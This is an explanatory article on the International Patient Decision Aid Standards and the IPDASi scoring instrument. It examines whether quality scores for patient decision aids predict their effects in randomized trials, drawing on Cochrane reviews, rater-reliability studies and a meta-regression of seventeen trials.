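# Whether IPDAS checklist scores predict how well patient decision aids work

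## Patient decision aids, the IPDAS checklist and how a good decision is measured

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people who face a medical choice with more than one reasonable option. It describes the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients work out which of those matter most to them. Since 2006, developers and researchers have had a common list of quality criteria for these tools, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which an international panel agreed on by vote. Researchers have also run more than two hundred randomized trials to test whether patients decide better with an aid than without one. Whether aids that score high on the checklist also do well in trials is less settled than the checklist's wide use might suggest.

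A man in his late fifties may wonder whether to have a PSA test, which measures prostate-specific antigen in the blood. A high level can point to prostate cancer, but harmless enlargement of the prostate also raises it, and some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused trouble. Some men have surgery or radiotherapy they did not need and live with incontinence or impotence afterwards. In other men, the test catches a dangerous tumour early enough to treat. Two men with the same facts can sensibly choose differently. In *Web-Based Versus Usual Care and Other Formats of Decision Aids*, Baptista, Teles Sampaio and colleagues (2018) call screening controversial and say many experts want doctor and patient to decide together, with the help of an aid.

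Without an aid, this man might get a few sentences from his doctor, a general leaflet about the prostate, or nothing. All of these count as "usual care" in the trials that Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) pooled in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the current review of the field from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. A good leaflet may explain the disease and its treatment well, but it lacks a focus on the point of decision, as Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) put it in the previous edition of the review. An aid names the choice (test or no test), gives the chances of a false alarm and of a missed cancer, describes what follows an abnormal result, and helps the man consider how much he minds each possible outcome. He takes all this to the consultation. The aid does not replace the doctor or recommend an option.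 Real aids often fall short of this description. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a meta-analysis of 19 trials, found that the aids gave most of the crucial benefits and harms but typically left out the properties of the test.

### A checklist made by vote

There were about 15 decision aids from academic institutions in 1999 and more than 500 aids by 2006, many from commercial producers. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2006) noted that some cited no evidence and others favoured one option. Trials had already shown that aids can change what patients choose, for instance by reducing the number of hysterectomies. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) recalls the resulting worry that an aid could lead patients to the wrong choice if its makers slanted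 it. Volunteers founded the IPDAS Collaboration in 2003 to set standards.

The collaboration used a Delphi process, in which people rate proposals separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and then rate again. Panels of experts first wrote background reports on 12 dimensions of quality, such as the presentation of probabilities, plain language and conflicts of interest, and the organisers drew 80 draft criteria from these reports. Of the 212 people they invited, 122 from 14 countries took part in the first round, and 104 of those completed the second. For each dimension, participants read a short summary of the evidence and rated every criterion from 1 (not important) to 9 (very important). The organisers added three criteria in response to comments from the first round, bringing the total to 83.

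The 122 raters were 77 researchers, 21 patients, 14 policy makers and 10 practitioners, so the organisers gave the four groups equal weight when calculating the median rating for each criterion. A criterion stayed on the list if its weighted median was 7 or more and the raters were not sharply divided. Seventy-four of the 83 criteria passed. The nine that failed included three of the five criteria on patients' stories and both criteria on trained coaches.

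Participants rated the criteria only for importance. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge the lack of ratings for feasibility and measurability as a weakness. Their reason for using consensus matters more for prediction. According to their methods section, they had substantial evidence that decision aids work as a whole but little on which components make them effective. Evidence did inform the ratings, since the summaries drew on a review of 34 trials and the criteria with the most empirical support were rated highest. Still, a panel's agreement that an item is important does not show that aids with the item work better than aids without it.

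The collaboration turned the surviving criteria into a checklist for users, which by the count of the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute has 64 items to mark as present or absent; several items merge two or three criteria. The IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS 2005* (2005) arranges them in three groups:

- Content, or what the aid shows. An aid should list the options, including the option of doing nothing, describe benefits and harms, give probabilities over the same time period and denominator, and ask patients which features matter most to them. Screening tests have extra items, one of them on the detection of disease that would never have caused problems.
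- Development, or how the makers went about it. They should test the aid with patients who face the decision, cite their evidence, give the date of the last update and disclose who paid.
- Effectiveness, or what the aid does for the people who use it. There should be an improvement in what patients know about their options, for example, and in the match between the option they choose and the features they care about.

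These headings do not quite separate the items a rater can check by reading the aid from those a rater cannot. The two main items on balance cover whether a reader can compare good and bad features and whether both get equal detail in fonts, order and statistics. They are listed under development, but anyone can check them by reading the aid, so they are presentational items, as are most of those under content. Checking an effectiveness item takes a study. *Development and acceptability of a patient decision aid for people with degenerative cervical myelopathy* (2026) reports that an aid for this condition, a compression of the spinal cord in the neck, met 21 of 23 quality criteria, and that the unmet ones involved evaluating its effectiveness, for example in a clinical trial. An aid can therefore come close to full marks before anyone knows whether it helps. But if a score includes points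 for proven effectiveness, using it to predict effectiveness is circular.

The collaboration has revised the standards several times and still decides them by vote. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, report the latest round, which had 202 participants from 26 countries. It produced seven qualifying criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten essential criteria meant to reduce biased decisions (three of them for screening only), and 54 enhancing criteria that might improve quality further. According to Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, a change needed 66% agreement in each of the four groups of voters. Evidence that an aid improves patients' knowledge, or the fit between their values and their choice, is on the enhancing list,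 so it is desirable but not required. Washington State has certified aids based on IPDAS criteria since 2016, and clinicians who use a certified aid there get stronger legal protection.

### What counts as deciding well

The number of men who take the PSA test is a poor measure of whether an aid has worked, because nobody knows how many men should choose the test, and the right number depends on what the men want. In the trials that the 2017 Cochrane review pooled, men with an aid chose the test about 12% less often than men without one, while the meta-analysis of 19 prostate trials found no significant difference. Neither result is good or bad in itself, so trials measure the quality of the decision, mostly through four outcomes.

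Knowledge is the simplest measure. Patients take a short test on the condition and the options, and researchers convert the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The control group's average shows baseline knowledge, which is how much patients know without the aid. In the 2017 review, control groups averaged 56.9, with a range from 27.0 to 85.2. Baseline knowledge limits how much any aid can improve scores, since patients who already score 85 can gain at most 15 points.

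Accurate risk perception is a narrower measure. It is the share of patients who correctly state how likely an outcome is, such as death from prostate cancer with and without screening.

Decisional conflict is a patient's self-reported uncertainty about a choice, along with the feeling of being uninformed, unclear about values or unsupported. The usual measure is the Decisional Conflict Scale, a 16-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Scores of 25 or less are associated with following through on a decision, and scores above 38 with putting it off. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer evaluating local treatment options* (2026) describes a trial with a large effect in men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer. The average score fell from 53 to 31 among men with the aid and stayed near 50 among the rest. However, the scale measures how patients feel,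 so a patient who confidently misunderstands the options may score as well as one who understands them.

Values-choice congruence is the measure closest to the checklist's ultimate purpose. Researchers find out what matters most to a patient, ideally check that the patient knows the basic facts, and then assess whether the choice fits those values. For example, a man who knows the figures, fears needless surgery more than a late diagnosis and declines the PSA test would count as a match. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (2026) documents that the instruments used to measure congruence differ considerably between studies.

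### The average effect and the spread around it

An effect size measures how much difference the aid made. For a scale such as knowledge, it can be the mean difference, which is the average score with the aid minus the average without it. For outcomes that a patient either reaches or does not, the 2024 Cochrane review uses the risk ratio, which is the share of patients who reach the outcome with the aid divided by the share who reach it without the aid. The review included 209 trials, with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, each of which is roughly the range of true average effects that fit the data.

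| Outcome | Effect of aids against usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | high |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as many patients (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | high |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | high |
| Unclear about own values (0–100) | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | high |
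| Clinician alone decides | 0.72 times as many patients (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | high |
| Values-choice congruence | 1.75 times as many patients (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | moderate |
| Regret about the decision | no clear difference (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | high |

These effects are substantial. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) estimates that for every four patients who use an aid, one more ends up with accurate expectations. The evidence on values-choice congruence is weaker because, according to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, only a small share of the trials reported it.

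Some studies report an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. The odds of an outcome are the share of patients who reach it divided by the share who do not. In the 2017 review about 269 of every 1000 patients in usual care had accurate risk perceptions, against 565 of every 1000 with an aid. The risk ratio is 0.565/0.269, or 2.1. The odds ratio for the same patients is

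$$\frac{0.565/0.435}{0.269/0.731} \approx 3.5.$$

Both are correct, but a reader who takes "3.5" to mean three and a half times as many patients will badly overrate the aid.

Almost all aids help to some degree. In the 2017 review 46 of the 52 trials that measured knowledge found a statistically significant gain. How much they help is another matter, and here the trials differ widely. Statisticians call such differences between trial results heterogeneity. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients With Cancer*, provide a recent example from 30 trials, 15 of which measured knowledge. Because those trials used 13 different knowledge tests, Chen and colleagues could not average the raw points. They used the standardized mean difference (SMD), which divides the difference between the two groups by the standard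 deviation, the typical spread of scores among patients:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean with aid} - \text{mean without aid}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The pooled standardized mean difference (SMD) for knowledge was 0.91, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.33. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient with an aid knew more than about 82% of patients without one. The SMD for decisional conflict was only −0.23.

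The heterogeneity in the knowledge result was extreme. Its usual measure is I², the percentage of the variation between trial results that goes beyond what chance would produce. It comes from a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each trial lies from the pooled average in relation to its own margin of error. With k trials, chance alone would give a Q of about k − 1, and

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}.$$

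Chen and colleagues treat an I² of 75% as high and found 95%, which means that Q was about twenty times the value expected from chance alone. Partly for this reason, they rate the certainty of the knowledge result as low. Cochrane's reviewers kept their rating for knowledge at high in 2017 because nearly all the effects were in the same direction. That is reasonable for judging whether aids work, but less helpful to someone choosing between several aids.

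Differences in the quality of the aids are only one possible source of the spread in results. The AAFP attributes the heterogeneity in the 2024 review to the mix of decisions, aids and outcome measures, and an easy knowledge test can make a good aid look useless. Chen and colleagues tried to explain the spread by format. Web-based aids had an SMD of 2.43 (1.22 to 3.64), compared with 0.47 (0.07 to 0.87) for brochures. Chen and colleagues see no clear evidence of a difference because, they say, the intervals overlap substantially, but the intervals reported here do not overlap. However, an effect of 2.43 standard deviations is so large that the trials behind it would need close examination before attributing it to the web format.

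Some apparent variation between aids is also due to chance. *Patient decision aids in breast surgery and breast reconstruction reduce decisional conflict* (2025) pools eight small studies. Two found improvements of about 13 points on the Decisional Conflict Scale, and the other six found no significant difference. Small studies of equally good aids can produce a similar spread of results by chance, and I² was only 37%. The pooled improvement of 3.1 points could also be due to chance.

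### Whether the score forecasts the effect

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a separately measured outcome. An entrance exam, for example, has it if students who score higher later get better grades. The Delphi vote supports the checklist in a different way, by showing that informed people agreed its items belong there. The checklist has predictive validity if, among aids tested in randomized trials, those with higher scores have larger effects. Testing this assumes that aids beat usual care on average, and it leaves open whether some criteria, such as disclosure of funding, belong on the checklist for reasons unrelated to what patients learn.

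The natural tool is meta-regression, a regression in which every data point is a whole trial. In its simplest form,

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + u_i + e_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the effect size in trial $i$ and $s_i$ is the score of the aid in that trial. The slope $\beta_1$ is the extra effect that goes with one more point of score. The term $u_i$ stands for real differences between trials that the score does not capture, and $e_i$ for chance; precise trials count for more. If the score predicts how well aids work, $\beta_1$ should be clearly above zero.

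Individual attributes of a decision aid can also be used to predict outcomes. Stacey, Carley and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Patient Decision Aid Attributes on Patient Outcomes*, compared single attributes across 149 trials. They found that a few, such as the inclusion of probabilities, were associated with better knowledge, with few or no differences in other outcomes. A total score is a cruder predictor because it adds up many attributes whether or not each one makes a difference.

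Comparing checklist scores with trial results across aids has a weakness that the trials themselves do not, because aids are not given high or low scores at random. Within a trial, chance decides who gets the aid, so the two groups are alike in other respects. High-scoring aids may come from richer teams, deal with easier decisions, or reach patients who knew less to begin with and so had more to gain. Any of these differences could create or hide a link between scores and effectiveness. The scores also need to vary. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (2026) found that 96% of 51 aids met the essential criterion for balance. An item that nearly every aid passes cannot be used to distinguish better aids from worse ones, though it may still be a good standard.

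With only a dozen or so trials, the confidence interval around $\beta_1$ will often run from a slope that would make the score very useful to a slope below zero. Such a result leaves open whether the score predicts how well the aids work. To show that it doesn't, researchers would need an interval narrow enough, and close enough to zero, to rule out any useful slope.

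## The IPDASi rating instrument and its test on thirty decision aids

A regression like this needs a comparable score for every aid. The 2006 checklist did not supply one because some items did not apply to some aids. Items about websites, for example, did not apply to paper leaflets. *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies* (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2009) describes how 25 members of the collaboration turned the checklist into IPDASi (the "i" stands for instrument), which gives each aid a total score from 0 to 100.

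The researchers began with three aids they already believed to differ in quality, a website on breast cancer surgery, an illustrated booklet on hormone replacement therapy and a short script about the PSA test. Yes-or-no ratings of these aids varied widely between raters, partly because some items combined two criteria. Five of the researchers then judged whether each item was clear and feasible to measure. The group reworded the items, dropped the ones about websites and replaced yes and no with a four-point scale. On the revised version, the booklet averaged 68.7, the website 46.0 and the PSA script 38.5, and the raters agreed closely. The group did not base its choice of items on how well aids with those items had performed in trials.

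### How raters score an aid

Version 3 of the instrument, the one that Elwyn and colleagues tested, has 47 items in 10 dimensions. Nine of the items form a dimension that applies only to screening and diagnostic tests, so an aid about treatment has 38 items in 9 dimensions. A rater reads the aid together with any papers on how its makers developed it. For each item the rater gives a 4 if the aid deals with the matter clearly and comprehensively, a 3 if there is room for improvement, a 2 if the aid fails to deal with it clearly and a 1 if it fails completely. There is no neutral grade. A rating $r$ becomes a score from 0 to 100:

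$$x = \frac{r-1}{3}\times 100,$$

so the four grades are worth 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The rater averages the items within each dimension, and the total is the average of the dimensions.

Suppose a hospital writes a leaflet for people with a torn knee cartilage who can choose between surgery and physiotherapy. The leaflet describes both options well and gives the chance of each outcome over the same two years. It names the hospital as funder and lists its references. Its writers interviewed patients and surgeons beforehand and showed them a draft, but they did not field-test the leaflet with people facing the choice, calculate its reading level or study its effects. A rater might score it like this:

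| Dimension | Ratings, item by item | Dimension score | Most that one item can add to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 83.3 | 1.4 |
| Probabilities | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 91.7 | 1.4 |
| Values | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| Decision guidance | 1, 3 | 33.3 | 5.6 |
| Development | 3, 3, 3, 4, 1, 1 | 50.0 | 1.9 |
| Evidence | 4, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 60.0 | 2.2 |
| Disclosure | 4, 3 | 83.3 | 5.6 |
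| Plain language | 1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Evaluation | 1, 1 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

The eight ratings for probabilities, for example, average 3.75, which becomes 91.7. The nine dimension scores add up to 451.7, so the total score, which is their average, is 50.2. If all 38 items counted equally, the same leaflet would score 64.0. Elwyn and colleagues calculated both kinds of average and decided through discussion to weight the dimensions equally.

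The last column shows the effect of equal weighting. Plain language has only one item, which covers whether the aid or its documentation reports a readability level. That item counts as much as all eight probability items together. If the hospital ran its text through readability software and printed the result, the rating could go from 1 to 4 and the total from 50.2 to 61.3, even if few patients could read text at that level. If the hospital instead deleted every probability from the leaflet, and the other ratings stayed the same, the total would fall by 10.2 points. If it did both, the total would be 51.1, slightly higher than at the start, even though the leaflet would no longer tell patients how likely any outcome was.

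Balance also counts for little in the score. The developers dissolved the checklist's separate balance section but kept its two main items, on comparison and equal detail. A third item covers whether the aid presents probabilities in a way that limits framing effects (people respond differently to "90% survive" than to "10% die"). Together the three are worth 4.2 of the 100 points, so a slanted aid could in principle get the lowest grade on all three and still score 95.8.

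Five of the nine dimensions, which make up more than half of the total score, depend on how the makers worked and what they documented. Some of this could plausibly affect patients, since a leaflet may well be clearer if its makers tried it out on patients. It is harder to see how printing the authors' credentials would help anyone understand the risks of knee surgery, though there may be other reasons to print them.

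Some reported IPDASi scores are unweighted. *Development of a Web-Based Multimedia Patient Decision Aid for Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2026) gives its aid 83.3 out of 100, based on 126 of a possible 144 points on 36 items. That is an average rating of 3.50, which rescales to 83.3 when every item counts equally. The developers had not measured readability with a standard formula. The bottom rating for this lowers the score by 2.8 points when the 36 items count equally and by at least 11 when the dimensions do, so readers need to know how scores were averaged before comparing them.

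### Thirty aids and eight raters

For the main test, Elwyn and colleagues drew three aids at random from each of five large producers, among them the Mayo Clinic and the Ottawa group. They found the other fifteen by writing to 36 developers of aids in the Cochrane inventory. Eighteen did not reply and 13 took part, so half of the sample came from developers willing to have their aids rated. Eight trained raters scored the aids, two to each, with one in Britain and one in North America. Rating a simple leaflet took about two hours, and rating a multimedia website took at least eight.

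The totals ranged from 32.9 to 81.5, the kind of spread needed to test whether scores predict how well aids work. An Australian booklet on genetic testing for breast and ovarian cancer risk scored highest, and a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention guide to prostate cancer screening for African American men scored lowest. Two other prostate screening aids in the sample scored 46.1 and 62.5, so scores for aids on the same decision varied by almost thirty points.

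The raters agreed fairly well. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between aids, was 0.80:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between aids}}{\text{variance between aids} + \text{variance from raters and chance}}$$

Elwyn and colleagues also estimated how imprecise a score would be if other people used the instrument. Their figures, which they label as standard deviations, are 6.6 points for two of their own raters, 9.3 for two raters whose scoring habits are unknown, and 13.1 for one such rater. If the label is right, a score from one unknown rater could easily be 26 points too high or too low. But the figures may be half-widths of 95% intervals, in which case a score from two unknown raters would usually be within about 9 points of the true score. They say in the methods section that they will report half-widths,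 and the intervals printed beside the thirty scores extend about 7 points either way, much closer to 6.6 than to twice that. A standard deviation of 13.1 would also exceed the spread among the aids themselves, about 12 points, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.80.

Even a 9-point difference matters because fourteen of the thirty aids scored between 43.2 and 52.6, and two new raters could easily put those fourteen in a different order. Training does not remove the differences between raters. In *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions*, Durand, Witt and colleagues (2015) had four trained raters score thirty aids, most of them not among these thirty, and estimated that the most generous rater gave the same aid about 7 points more than the strictest did.

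Rating errors of this kind make it harder to detect a link with trial results. If the errors are unrelated to how well the aids work, they flatten the slope of a regression by a factor equal to the reliability of the score:

$$\beta_{\text{observed}} \approx \text{reliability}\times\beta_{\text{true}}.$$

With a reliability of 0.80, a true gain of half a knowledge point per point of score would be measured as 0.4 points. This loss is tolerable and would not hide a strong relationship. Scores from a single untrained rater could reduce the measured gain further.

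IPDASi also has a short form of 19 items, three of which apply only to aids about tests. The developers chose items that had the highest possible median in the 2006 vote and that represented the main ideas of each dimension, though none came from the ones on plain language or decision guidance. Scores on the short form correlated with full scores at 0.87. The correlation is high partly because the short form is a subset of the full instrument and both scores came from the same ratings. Some aids still scored very differently on the two forms. A website on blood pressure medicine scored 51.8 on the full instrument and 35.5 on the short form, while a guide to early prostate cancer scored 65.5 on the full instrument and 80.9 on the short form. Elwyn and colleagues intended the short form for setting a minimum standard and did not recommend it for ranking aids.

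The study compared raters with each other and items with each other but measured no patient outcomes, so these figures don't show that high-scoring aids work better. Two raters can agree perfectly on whether a leaflet names its funder, for example, but their agreement is not evidence of how much patients learn from it. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed further checks, including whether patients in controlled trials had poor knowledge of probabilities when they used aids that scored low for probabilities. Other researchers later took up that test.

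### Points for having worked

The evaluation dimension complicates any test of whether the total score predicts how well aids work. Raters award points on its two items for evidence that the aid improves knowledge and values-choice congruence, which are two of the main outcomes the score would have to predict.

Imagine that the hospital tests its knee leaflet in a trial and finds clear gains on both outcomes. The two ratings go from 1 to 4, and the total rises from 50.2 to 61.3 without a word of the leaflet changing. A researcher who later plots totals against trial results will find this leaflet with a higher score and a good result, and the good result is the reason for the higher score. To see how this affects a whole set of aids, let $E$ be the evaluation score, $P$ the average of the other eight dimensions and $d$ the effect in the trial. Then

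$$S = \tfrac{8}{9}P + \tfrac{1}{9}E, \qquad \operatorname{cov}(S,d) = \tfrac{8}{9}\operatorname{cov}(P,d) + \tfrac{1}{9}\operatorname{cov}(E,d).$$

If an aid's content and development were unrelated to its effect, so that $\operatorname{cov}(P,d)$ were zero, the total would still rise with the effect, because raters gave the points in $E$ for good results.

How much this circularity matters depends on how many aids earned the points. *What information is used in treatment decision aids?* (2017) applied the short form to ten aids. Nine got credit for improving knowledge and seven for improving the quality of decisions, but only five got credit for stating how often outcomes occur. Durand and colleagues took all thirty of their aids from trials in the 2009 Cochrane review, and 25 had evidence of better knowledge. A point that most aids earn does little to distinguish them. Only 11 of the thirty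 had evidence of a better match between values and choice, so in that sample the circularity would be a bigger worry for a researcher trying to predict that match than for one trying to predict knowledge.

These items have a second flaw as predictors. Developers cannot earn the points if they never ran a study or if their study found no benefit, so a low evaluation score can mean either.

Elwyn and colleagues still had a good reason to include the evaluation items. They expected some developers to argue that an aid that met the other criteria did not need an evaluation, and they disagreed because researchers did not yet know which components make aids work. Proof that an aid helps is surely useful to a patient or hospital choosing one. But a researcher testing whether the rest of the score predicts that proof has to leave out the evaluation dimension or use a single other dimension, such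 as probabilities.

### Pass marks instead of a total

By the early 2010s several countries wanted to certify decision aids, but a total out of 100 does not show which ones to approve. *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids* (Joseph-Williams, Newcombe and colleagues, 2014) reports another Delphi vote, with 101 people in the first round and 87 in the second, which led to version 4.0. According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, the voters considered how much harmful bias a missing or badly done item could introduce into a patient's decision. Eleven experts then sorted the items into three groups, using the votes and comments, the 2006 ratings and feedback from trained raters. The number of items fell from 47 to 44, mainly because the three items on what the options feel like physically, psychologically and socially were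 merged.

- Six qualifying criteria define a decision aid. It must describe the condition, the decision, the options, their benefits, their harms and what it is like to live with the consequences.
- Ten certification criteria guard against harmful bias. Four of them apply only to tests. The rest are equal detail for good and bad features, the source of funding, citations, a publication date, an update policy and a statement of uncertainty.
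- Twenty-eight quality criteria make an aid better, but the experts did not think that leaving one out posed a high risk of bias.

An aid needs a "yes" on every qualifying criterion and at least a 3 on every certification criterion that applies. *Updated Decision Aid Enabling Women to Choose* reports that its aid on epidural pain relief in childbirth met all of these requirements and 15 of the 28 quality criteria.

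The quality group contains many of the items one might expect to affect learning, including every surviving probability item except the one on uncertainty, and the item on whether the aid prompts patients to consider which features matter most to them. In principle, an aid could therefore be certified without telling patients how likely each outcome is, as long as it acknowledged the uncertainty. Both evaluation items are also in the quality group, so certification at least avoids the circularity.

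When Durand and colleagues applied the new thresholds to their thirty aids, twenty-five qualified as decision aids and only three met the certification criteria. The most common failings were the lack of an update policy (25 aids) and missing citations (14 aids). Durand and colleagues describe the changes needed as relatively minor, but adding a sentence about the next update is unlikely to change what patients understand. Aids with higher total scores also did not always meet the certification criteria. An aid on heart disease passed with a total of 58.7, while eight aids with higher totals failed, including a booklet on birth after a caesarean that scored 69.6.

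Version 4.0 is still in use. Li, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke*, applied it to nine aids for patients or relatives who must decide within hours of a stroke whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug. The drug can restore blood flow to the brain, but it can also cause bleeding there. Three aids met all six qualifying criteria, and none met all the applicable certification criteria. One aid that deserves suspicion did rate poorly, failing three qualifying criteria and most of the quality criteria. It is a manual that presents the drug's benefits first and leaves the risks and costs to the end. More families agreed to the drug after going through the manual. The researchers who tested it counted this as a success, but a higher rate of consent does not show that the families decided well.

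At the other end of the table, an online aid called Understanding Stroke got full marks on all 23 quality criteria that applied. Two of these criteria cover evaluation, so the marks imply evidence that the aid improves knowledge and the match between values and choice. Yet Li and colleagues also write that its makers have done only development work and preliminary usability testing, and that no clinical study has confirmed an effect on the quality of decisions. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the most likely explanation is that the raters were generous. In any case, the studies of the stroke aids are not enough to settle whether scores predict how well an aid works. Most covered design and usability or measured consent rates and time to treatment, and only one used the Decisional Conflict Scale.

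Some researchers convert version 4.0 ratings back into a total, and their percentages are easy to misread. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* (2026) added up ratings from 1 to 4 on 29 criteria and reported each sum as a share of the maximum of 116. An aid with the lowest rating on every criterion would still get 25%. The five aids scored from 42% to 75%, which would be about 23 to 67 if rescaled to run from 0 to 100, as in IPDASi. The aid with the highest total was also the only one tested in a randomized trial, and aids get points for favourable evidence of that sort.

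### Version 5.0

The Ottawa Patient Decision Aids Group's *IPDAS Versions & Use* now lists the 2006 checklist, the 47-item instrument and version 4.0 as older versions. Version 5.0, which Volk and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces them and has qualifying, essential and enhancing criteria. The Ottawa group already uses it in its public inventory, where developers register their own aids against the criteria and the group does an administrative review before listing them.

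Several of the changes affect the weaknesses above. In the policy brief on version 5.0, Stacey and colleagues list a reading level of grade 8 or lower as one way to meet the guidelines on health literacy, whereas version 3 gave credit for reporting any level. The essential criterion for balance now covers neutral, non-directive and complete presentation as well as equal treatment of good and bad features. But the voters moved the statement of uncertainty from the essential list to the enhancing one, where the other items on probabilities remain. An aid can also qualify without any prompt to consider what matters most, as long as it describes what the options' consequences are like.

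The brief contains no formula for a total score, and researchers have so far reported counts. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, 24 of 51 aids met all seven essential criteria that apply outside screening. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* (2026) reports that an aid for people with this condition met every criterion that applied to it. Its developers compared the aid with the criteria themselves, checked the result with two experts on their panel, and made a few last edits to meet the new criteria. Developers are supposed to use a standard this way, and as they do, aids will increasingly meet all or nearly all of the criteria.

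Version 5.0 also has more of the circular items. It lists eight kinds of evidence that an aid helps patients, for example to know their options or to choose in line with their values, while IPDASi listed two.

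## Seventeen trials: probability scores and patients' knowledge of risks

The probabilities dimension of IPDASi avoids this circularity because none of its eight items gives credit for a good trial result. The obvious outcome for its scores to predict is whether patients can say how likely the outcomes of each option are. Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013) tested whether they do in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge*, using trials from the 2011 edition of the Cochrane review. Two of the five authors, Dawn Stacey and Carol Bennett, had helped to develop IPDASi.

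### How the trials were chosen and scored

The 2011 review covered 86 trials published up to the end of 2009. Fourteen of them had usable figures on accurate risk perception. Gentles and colleagues requested unpublished figures for six more trials and received them for three, bringing the total to 17. The decisions included screening for colorectal and prostate cancer, surgery and chemotherapy for breast cancer, and hormone therapy after the menopause.

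In all 17 trials, the aid gave probabilities and the control group's material did not. Some control patients got only usual care, some got general information about the disease, and some got a simpler aid without the numbers. The trials therefore show what patients gain from an aid with probabilities compared with no probabilities. Only the regression compares good presentations of the numbers with poor ones, and it does so by comparing one trial with another.

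In every trial, more patients knew the probabilities with an aid than without one, on average 1.80 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.16). But the risk ratios ranged from 1.12 to 5.28, and I² was 87%, so there was plenty of variation for a quality score to explain.

Gentles and colleagues tested only three explanations: the type of control material, the probabilities score and baseline knowledge. They kept the list short because testing many explanations would probably have turned up a false one by chance. The type of control made no clear difference (P = 0.11).

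Two trained raters scored each aid on the eight items, which cover whether the aid gives event rates, states the time period, lets patients compare probabilities across options, describes the uncertainty, shows the numbers in more than one way and avoids slanted framing. The raters could not obtain one aid, so the regression on the score includes 16 trials. The aids' scores ranged from 33 to 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

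The outcome in the regressions is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, ln(OR). Risk ratios would have been a bad choice because their maximum depends on how many control patients already know the answer. If 66% do, a perfect aid can achieve a risk ratio of only 1.5, whereas if 8% do, it could reach 12.5. Odds ratios have no such limit, and among the measures Gentles and colleagues tried, ln(OR) varied least between trials and depended least on baseline knowledge.

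### The score on its own

With the score as the only predictor, the fitted line was

$$\ln(\text{OR}) = 0.253 + 0.013\times\text{score}.$$

The predicted odds ratio is $e^{0.68}$, or about 2.0, for an aid that scores 33 and $e^{1.55}$, or about 4.7, for one that scores 100. If 40 of every 100 patients would know the probabilities without an aid, the line predicts that about 57 would know them with the low-scoring aid and about 76 with the high-scoring one, a difference that would matter to a hospital choosing between the two.

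The slope was statistically significant (P = 0.037), and the score accounted for 28% of the variation in effects, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.53. But the estimate is very imprecise. Calculated from the P value, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.001 to 0.025. At the lower end, the best aid's odds ratio would be 6% larger than the worst aid's, and at the upper end it would be more than five times as large. The analysis also tested three explanations at once. A common adjustment for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, which the score's P value would not meet.

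### Baseline knowledge

The share of control patients who knew the probabilities ranged from 8% to 77%. To put it on the same scale as the effects, Gentles and colleagues used its log-odds,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_0)=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the share who answered correctly without the aid. This predictor did much better than the score. It accounted for 52% of the variation, with P = 0.001, and the slope was −0.436. The fewer patients knew the answer beforehand, the larger the effect of the aid. After a correction described below, the line predicts an odds ratio of 4.6 where 20% of patients know the answer without the aid, 2.4 where half do and 1.4 where three quarters do.

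There is a statistical trap in this regression, because baseline knowledge is on both sides of it. With $p_1$ for the share who answer correctly with the aid,

$$\ln(\text{OR})=\operatorname{logit}(p_1)-\operatorname{logit}(p_0).$$

If the control group in some trial happens to do badly, its baseline looks too low and the effect of the aid looks too large. Bad luck alone can thus produce a downward slope. In the simplest case, if $\lambda$ is the reliability of the measured baseline and $\beta$ the true slope,

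$$\beta_{\text{observed}}\approx\lambda\beta-(1-\lambda),$$

so noise pulls the slope towards −1. Gentles and colleagues corrected for this, and their slope moved from −0.436 to −0.466. That is a little odd. By the formula a correction should flatten the slope, to about −0.41 if the reliability is 0.95. Their method is more elaborate than the formula and gives precise trials more weight, which may account for the difference. In any case the change is small, and the slope stays well away from zero.

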